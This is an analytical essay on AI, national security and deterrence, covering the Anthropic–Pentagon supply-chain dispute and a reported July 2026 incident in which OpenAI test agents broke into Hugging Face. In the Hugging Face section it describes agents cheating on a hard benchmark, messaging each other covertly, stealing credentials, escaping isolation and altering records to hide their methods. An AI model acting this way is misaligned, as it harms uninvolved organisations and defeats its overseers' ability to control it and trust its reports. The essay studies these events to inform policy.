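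In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which would make "lawful" a weak limit.

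On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, whom the administration now calls the secretary of war, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but demanded agreement by 27 February. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of military contracts, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

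Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

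An early analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers. It acknowledged that Claude raised some real reliability concerns for a military customer, but argued that the designation went further than the law allowed.

### Mythos and the June orders

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a project to provide its new model, Claude Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic restricted who could use the model because it could help attackers as well as defenders find software flaws. In the inequality, giving defenders a head start lowers s for everyone who runs the software they repair. Restricting access also meant that a private company was deciding who got that protection first.

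Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement and later gave government partners access. News reports that month said the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and by June there were reports that Anthropic was helping the NSA use it for offensive operations. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was removing Anthropic's products from its systems at the time. The Northern District of California noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

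In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

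That seems right, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose two products for nearly three weeks has good reason to treat the next voluntary request as an order. It would also struggle to find out what the government expects. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### The arguments in court

Anthropic had sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The government's basic argument is that a supplier able to alter or withhold a model is a security risk. Anthropic trains its own principles into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) says that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon also cited the 3 January operation in which US forces captured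 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two prohibitions, but officials would have had to call the company for approval in real time. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at a hearing in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Hegseth made the argument in constitutional terms, saying that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", decide how the military fights.

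Anthropic replied that it was setting terms for its own product, as suppliers ordinarily do. In Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer says that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. He had also confirmed before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

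The company also said it could not interfere with a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, because it could not see what officials asked the model, change it or shut it down. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government had accepted them for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance. Anthropic therefore argued that the designation was retaliation for its public criticism of the administration. It feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the designation.

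In the litigation, the government has backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model and sabotage it. It has a better argument about future models, because the Pentagon will want newer versions of Claude, which Anthropic will train, and tests before deployment can't show how a model will behave in every situation. But the government concedes that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its argument therefore supports stricter testing and buying from several suppliers more than excluding one. Anthropic at least made its objections public, which makes them easier to plan around than objections a supplier kept hidden.

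### Conflicting rulings

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

| Question | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No | Yes, because motive is irrelevant |
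| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one first | Yes, a prompt hearing afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

The rulings are compatible on the definition because the courts were reading different statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower one, but held that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It answered the point about deployed models by saying that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

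The courts do disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the regulator of housing finance had to stop using it too, or why Hegseth tried to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later retreated from that ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The California court's account of the motive fits these facts better, at least for the first and broadest orders.

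The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, many of which want to sell to the government.

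In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not return as a customer, since MeriTalk reports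 that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

### A secret about encryption

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private. It described both attacks in detail because, according to Anthropic, neither affected any system in use.

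The next discoveries were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

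The government's earlier statements had not been very clear. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes two from 2 December. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week and that officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people down.

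Two private companies knew before Washington did that some of the internet's encryption was weaker than almost everyone believed, and Washington learned it because they chose to report it. They mention no legal duty to do so in their statement. The Pentagon still officially regarded one of them as a supply chain risk. The episode is good evidence that cooperation can survive a bitter lawsuit, though both companies also had a selfish reason to report, since they depend on the same encryption as everyone else.

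It also creates suspicion, because a government that learns of such a flaw early could use it to read other countries' messages. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has done this, but a foreign intelligence service has good reason to consider it. The suspicion is hard to dispel because the companies can't reassure anyone without revealing what they found.

### Starlink over Crimea

The best-known earlier case of an owner's choices affecting a war involves Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's army came to depend on it soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian forces wanted to use it to guide explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered coverage there switched off, then corrected this. Starlink had never been active around Crimea, and Musk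 refused an urgent request to activate it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink cut in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost their connections as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave Washington a formal say in a service that SpaceX had begun largely as emergency help.

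Starlink illustrates the danger Michael described much better than Claude does. SpaceX runs a live network and can change its coverage from hour to hour, while Anthropic hands over a finished model that keeps working without the company's involvement. But if a military used Claude through an ordinary commercial account, Anthropic could close the account.

The Crimean case also shows how an enemy can benefit from private ownership. According to Isaacson, Musk had spoken to the Russian ambassador in Washington, who warned that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. If that warning influenced Musk, Russia stopped a Ukrainian operation by persuading one businessman. Governments receive such warnings too, but they have intelligence agencies to judge whether the threats are bluffs. Musk later said he would have activated the service if the US president had told him to. Russia would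 then have had to persuade the president as well.

### Threatening with someone else's model

If a government needs a company's help to retaliate, deterrence also depends on how likely the attacker thinks the company is to help. If that probability is k, the expected penalty falls from arP to akrP. In the version of the starting case where r was 0.3, the expected penalty was 48 and the attack was worth 40 before punishment, so deterrence narrowly worked. It now fails if k is below about 0.83, so an attacker who sees a one-in-four chance that the company will refuse would go ahead.

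A second supplier helps a great deal. If two companies would each agree with only 0.6 probability, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 0.84, which is just enough. But they may not decide independently. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, which suggests that engineers at competing companies share some objections.

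In practice the United States is in a stronger position than in this example. It can punish an attacker with sanctions, prosecutions or missiles, none of which requires Claude. Anthropic's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations, so the dispute was not about the kind of retaliation most relevant to cyberattacks. And the Pentagon can keep using a model it already holds. A state can therefore make a credible threat with a capability it doesn't own, as long as it has a working copy and the right to use it. The threat weakens over time, because rivals' models improve and the supplier may refuse to provide the next copy.

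The designation could have raised or lowered k. Other developers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses, which makes them more likely to agree. But it also gives them a reason never to sell to the military, since a company that had never supplied the Pentagon would have less to lose. A foreign government could conclude that Washington will discipline its AI companies, or that Washington has cut itself off from one of its best models.

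A rival would also find it hard to tell a company's policy from the state's. When Anthropic decided who could use Mythos first, a foreign government that was left out could have mistaken the decision for American policy. The Commerce Department was responsible when two models disappeared on 12 June, but customers might have suspected a technical fault or a commercial decision. On 5 December two companies spoke in their own names, but they had agreed with officials what to say.

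Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Companies hacking as government contractors under the August 2026 memorandum would plainly meet this test. A company that gave the NSA a model for one purpose and sold it to banks for another would meet it for only some of its work. But the evidence of a state's instructions or control is usually in contracts and emails that a rival state can't read.

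This confusion is dangerous because a rival might blame Washington for a company's own research or dismiss a real government warning as one company's marketing. Washington could reduce the risk by announcing when it has given a company an order, but it has been reluctant to do so even with its voluntary framework.

### Contract, licence, order or ownership

A better contract would close the gap with the fewest drawbacks. It could require the supplier to leave a working copy of its model on government computers, give long notice before ending support, and let the Pentagon test each new version before the old one is withdrawn. The parties would agree on any prohibited uses in advance, so they wouldn't have to settle them by telephone in the middle of an operation. Michael was right that an army can't work that way. A company could still refuse, and the government may have to accept limits it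 dislikes or use a weaker model. That is a modest drawback if there are several capable suppliers, and a company that signs willingly still has reasons to report things like the encryption flaws.

Licensing solves a different problem. A government that must approve every frontier model can stop a dangerous release, but it can't use a licence to make a company retrain a model for war unless it abuses the power. Licensing would also delay new models for customers, including the defenders who need them most, and give a regulator the means to punish critics. The events of February give grounds for worrying about such punishment. The government could also be blamed for the models it approves. If Washington had licensed a model that foreign criminals then used to shut down a hospital, the victims would ask why the government had approved it.

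Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. The law would probably work best in its long-standing use, putting government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Using it to make a company remove restrictions, or train a new model without them, would be much more open to challenge. The practical objection is stronger than the legal one, because the government can seize an existing model's files, but the next model depends on a few hundred specialists who can resign or work slowly. Companies that expected to lose control of their most powerful models would also have a reason to tell officials less about them.

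State ownership would remove k from the calculation. It is by far the most expensive choice, because the government would have to pay for the company or build a rival, then fund each new generation of models without the private customers who now pay for much of it. It would probably also need approval from Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

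Government ownership would also remove a check. Anthropic could refuse to help with the mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with other customers. In a government laboratory, only the laboratory's own officials could object. A foreign rival would no longer have to guess whose policy the laboratory was carrying out, and could much more easily argue that the data centre was a military target.

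## OpenAI and Hugging Face: an intrusion nobody ordered

In the earlier cases, someone had chosen to attack. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The company did not find out until a week after the intrusion ended. A deterrent threat only works on someone who can decide to hold back, and it is hard to say who that was here.

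### A test that reached other companies

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. To see the models' full ability, it had left out safeguards that it uses in its products. It had also tried to isolate the tests from the internet. According to OpenAI, the research model did most of what followed.

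The test included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. When agents (copies of a model, each working on one exercise) got stuck on these, they looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the AI testing organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had begun exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. They expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

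The agents took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
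| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to the tests and decide they need not stop them |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system; it resumes testing two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
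| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models.

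OpenAI locked the research model away, paused part of its training of new models and kept its largest planned run on hold. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during such tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

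Anthropic found the same problem when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In three incidents, Claude had got into the systems of outside organisations. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

### Can a threat reach an AI agent?

OpenAI never decided to attack Hugging Face, so there was no decision that a threat of sanctions could have changed. The agents did choose to attack, but nobody had threatened them. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that such threats would work. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change course, and that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to respond that way. They recommend monitoring, tighter secrecy about defences, and response teams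 prepared in advance.

The July agents partly fit this description. They responded to one possible penalty, disqualification by the scorer, by trying to hide how they had got their answers. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small tests. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, so threatening to fail an individual agent would have had little effect.

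Deterrence by denial would not have worked well either, because better defences can stop these agents but won't discourage them from trying. An agent with plenty of time left lost almost nothing by trying again and expected no punishment beyond a failed test. With C and P near zero in the inequality, the result stays positive however small s becomes. Consistent with this, 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

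Some agents held back. One described what it saw as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and concluded that it should not take part. It was respecting a limit on acceptable behaviour, not avoiding a penalty. Most agents that recognised the problem joined anyway, often to help the others. Better instructions and controls look more promising than threats. When OpenAI later tested models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to break into systems during the exercises fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

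None of this shows how a future system would respond to a threat to shut it down. It might comply, or it might hide its activity better, as some of the July agents tried to do.

### What pressure on the company can do

OpenAI is subject to liability, regulation and reputational pressure. But Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out that the main American anti-hacking law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) finds it unclear who is responsible for an agent's acts under computer misuse law. A negligence claim against OpenAI would fit the facts better.

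State officials are looking at other laws. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show they would be run safely. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. Stopping the tests would prevent this kind of accident, but OpenAI would then release models knowing less about what they can do.

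On 23 July, two US representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report only incidents outside structured testing, so they might not have to report another accident like this one. The damage to OpenAI's reputation was more immediate, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost in the millions.

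Liability for an intrusion like this one is a form of accident prevention rather than deterrence, because OpenAI had nothing to gain from entering Hugging Face that a penalty could outweigh. Lawyers often say that liability "deters" carelessness, and it could influence choices OpenAI made, such as resuming the tests in July. But it can only make the company take more care. As in the Gordon–Loeb example, more spending reduces the risk without eliminating it, so even a company that responded perfectly to every incentive could have an accident.

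Heavy penalties can also discourage disclosure. Suppose a company loses F if it reports an accident, and H if it hides the accident and is caught, which happens with probability q. Reporting is better for the company only if F is less than qH. If q is 0.2, the loss from being caught must be more than five times the loss from reporting. Two organisations did not notice Claude, which suggests that q can be low. Officials should therefore punish concealment much more severely than an accident that the company promptly reports.

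### If the victim had been a foreign ministry

The agents used other people's accounts to relay traffic and store files, so they could have used a foreign ministry's account if its password had leaked, even though the ministry would have had no answers to ExploitGym. Suppose this happened, and the ministry traced the intrusion to OpenAI.

The United States would be responsible under international law only if the intrusion counted as its own act and broke one of its obligations. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles give several grounds for treating an act as the state's own:

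1. A state answers for its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies. OpenAI is not one of them. The answer would change if government testers had been running the model themselves, as they might when a company gives them access before release.
2. A state answers for a company that its law empowers to exercise government authority, such as a firm running a prison, while the company is doing that work. Testing its own product is not government work, even if the company also has a Pentagon contract.
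3. A state answers for people it instructs, directs or controls. Nobody in Washington told OpenAI to enter the ministry. General support would not be enough either. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels but did not answer for their abuses, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them.
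4. A state answers for an act that it later adopts as its own. If the agents had copied diplomatic messages and American officials had knowingly kept and used them, the ministry could make this argument. Failing to condemn the intrusion would not be enough.

The intrusion would therefore probably not count as an act of the United States. If it did, the ministry would still have to show that it breached international law, and states disagree about whether such intrusions do. France holds that another state violates French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems, while Britain doubts that sovereignty by itself prohibits such intrusions. Calling the intrusion an accident would not necessarily give the United States a defence, because the articles do not make intent a general requirement.

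The ministry could also argue that the United States had failed in its duty to prevent harm from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The court did not decide who had laid the mines that damaged British warships, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Germany and the Netherlands accept that this duty of due diligence binds states in cyberspace, but the United States, Britain and Israel doubt it.

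Even under the stricter view, the duty depends on knowledge. Nothing public suggests that Washington knew of the intrusion while it was happening, and OpenAI did not know either. After OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, Washington would have had to act once it learned of that connection. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, but a government does not automatically know what its companies know. Washington would find it harder to claim ignorance if a similar intrusion happened again.

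Unless the United States had breached international law, the ministry's government could not lawfully take countermeasures, but it could still expel diplomats, restrict trade or investigate OpenAI under its own law.

### When an accident looks like espionage

The ministry would probably have to choose a response before its lawyers had the facts. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions from many short-lived machines, and had to separate real damage from decoys. A ministry that saw this would reasonably suspect an intelligence service. A denial from Washington would prove little, since governments routinely deny spying. Just Security notes that OpenAI was among eight companies that had agreed in May to make their AI available on the Pentagon's classified systems, so a rival could easily dismiss the test as a cover story.

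Malicious code had escaped its makers' control before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student, released a program that copied itself far faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. A court convicted him because the law required only an intent to enter the computers, not to damage them. Stuxnet spread from Iran to computers in many other countries but did little harm there because it was written to sabotage only particular equipment. NotPetya did great damage far outside Ukraine.

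In each of the earlier cases, people had written the instructions that the code followed. Analysts could work out Stuxnet's intended target by examining its code. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about the test, and they wrote new tools as they went. No one could have found Hugging Face on a list of targets beforehand. The choice was deliberate and looked deliberate, but it showed only what the agents were looking for, not what OpenAI wanted. Unlike NotPetya, the agents ran on their developer's own computers, so OpenAI could switch them off.

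Agents that a government sent against real targets would be more dangerous. Just Security warns that if the operators lost control of them, it could lead to a direct military confrontation. The legal answer would change too, because a state that effectively controls an operation can be responsible for it even if those carrying it out ignore particular instructions.

Prompt notice would help, but a ministry also needs a reason to believe it. Suppose the ministry initially thinks there is a 5% chance that an intrusion is an accident. If the other government would claim an accident in 90% of real accidents and 10% of attacks, its claim raises that chance only to about 32%. Suppose the government also opens the company's records to inspectors. If 90% of real accidents, but only 1% of attacks, come with records that satisfy the inspectors, the chance rises to about 83% instead. These figures are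 invented, but they show why evidence that is hard to fake matters more than a quick denial.

In July, OpenAI gave notice nine days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face, because it had not recognised what was happening. Monitoring agents also helps to prevent escalation, since a company can't give prompt notice of an intrusion it hasn't detected.

METR's investigation shows both the value and the limits of opening the records. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and invited them back when they found gaps. But it set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR said its report disclosed every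 removal that was important to its conclusions, but a rival government would want to help choose the inspectors and would want records that the agents could not alter. OpenAI says the agents' attempts never affected the records its monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with the altered entries that METR found.

A direct line between governments would let the ministry ask about an intrusion before retaliating. Washington and Moscow already have one, which Obama used in 2016 to warn Russia about the election. For an AI accident, the officials who answer the call would also need a way to reach the company at any hour and have the agents stopped. Generous and colleagues support confidence-building measures of this general kind, though they call them imperfect. But asking about an intrusion reveals that the ministry has noticed it, and if the intruders are spies after all, they will know to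 change their methods.
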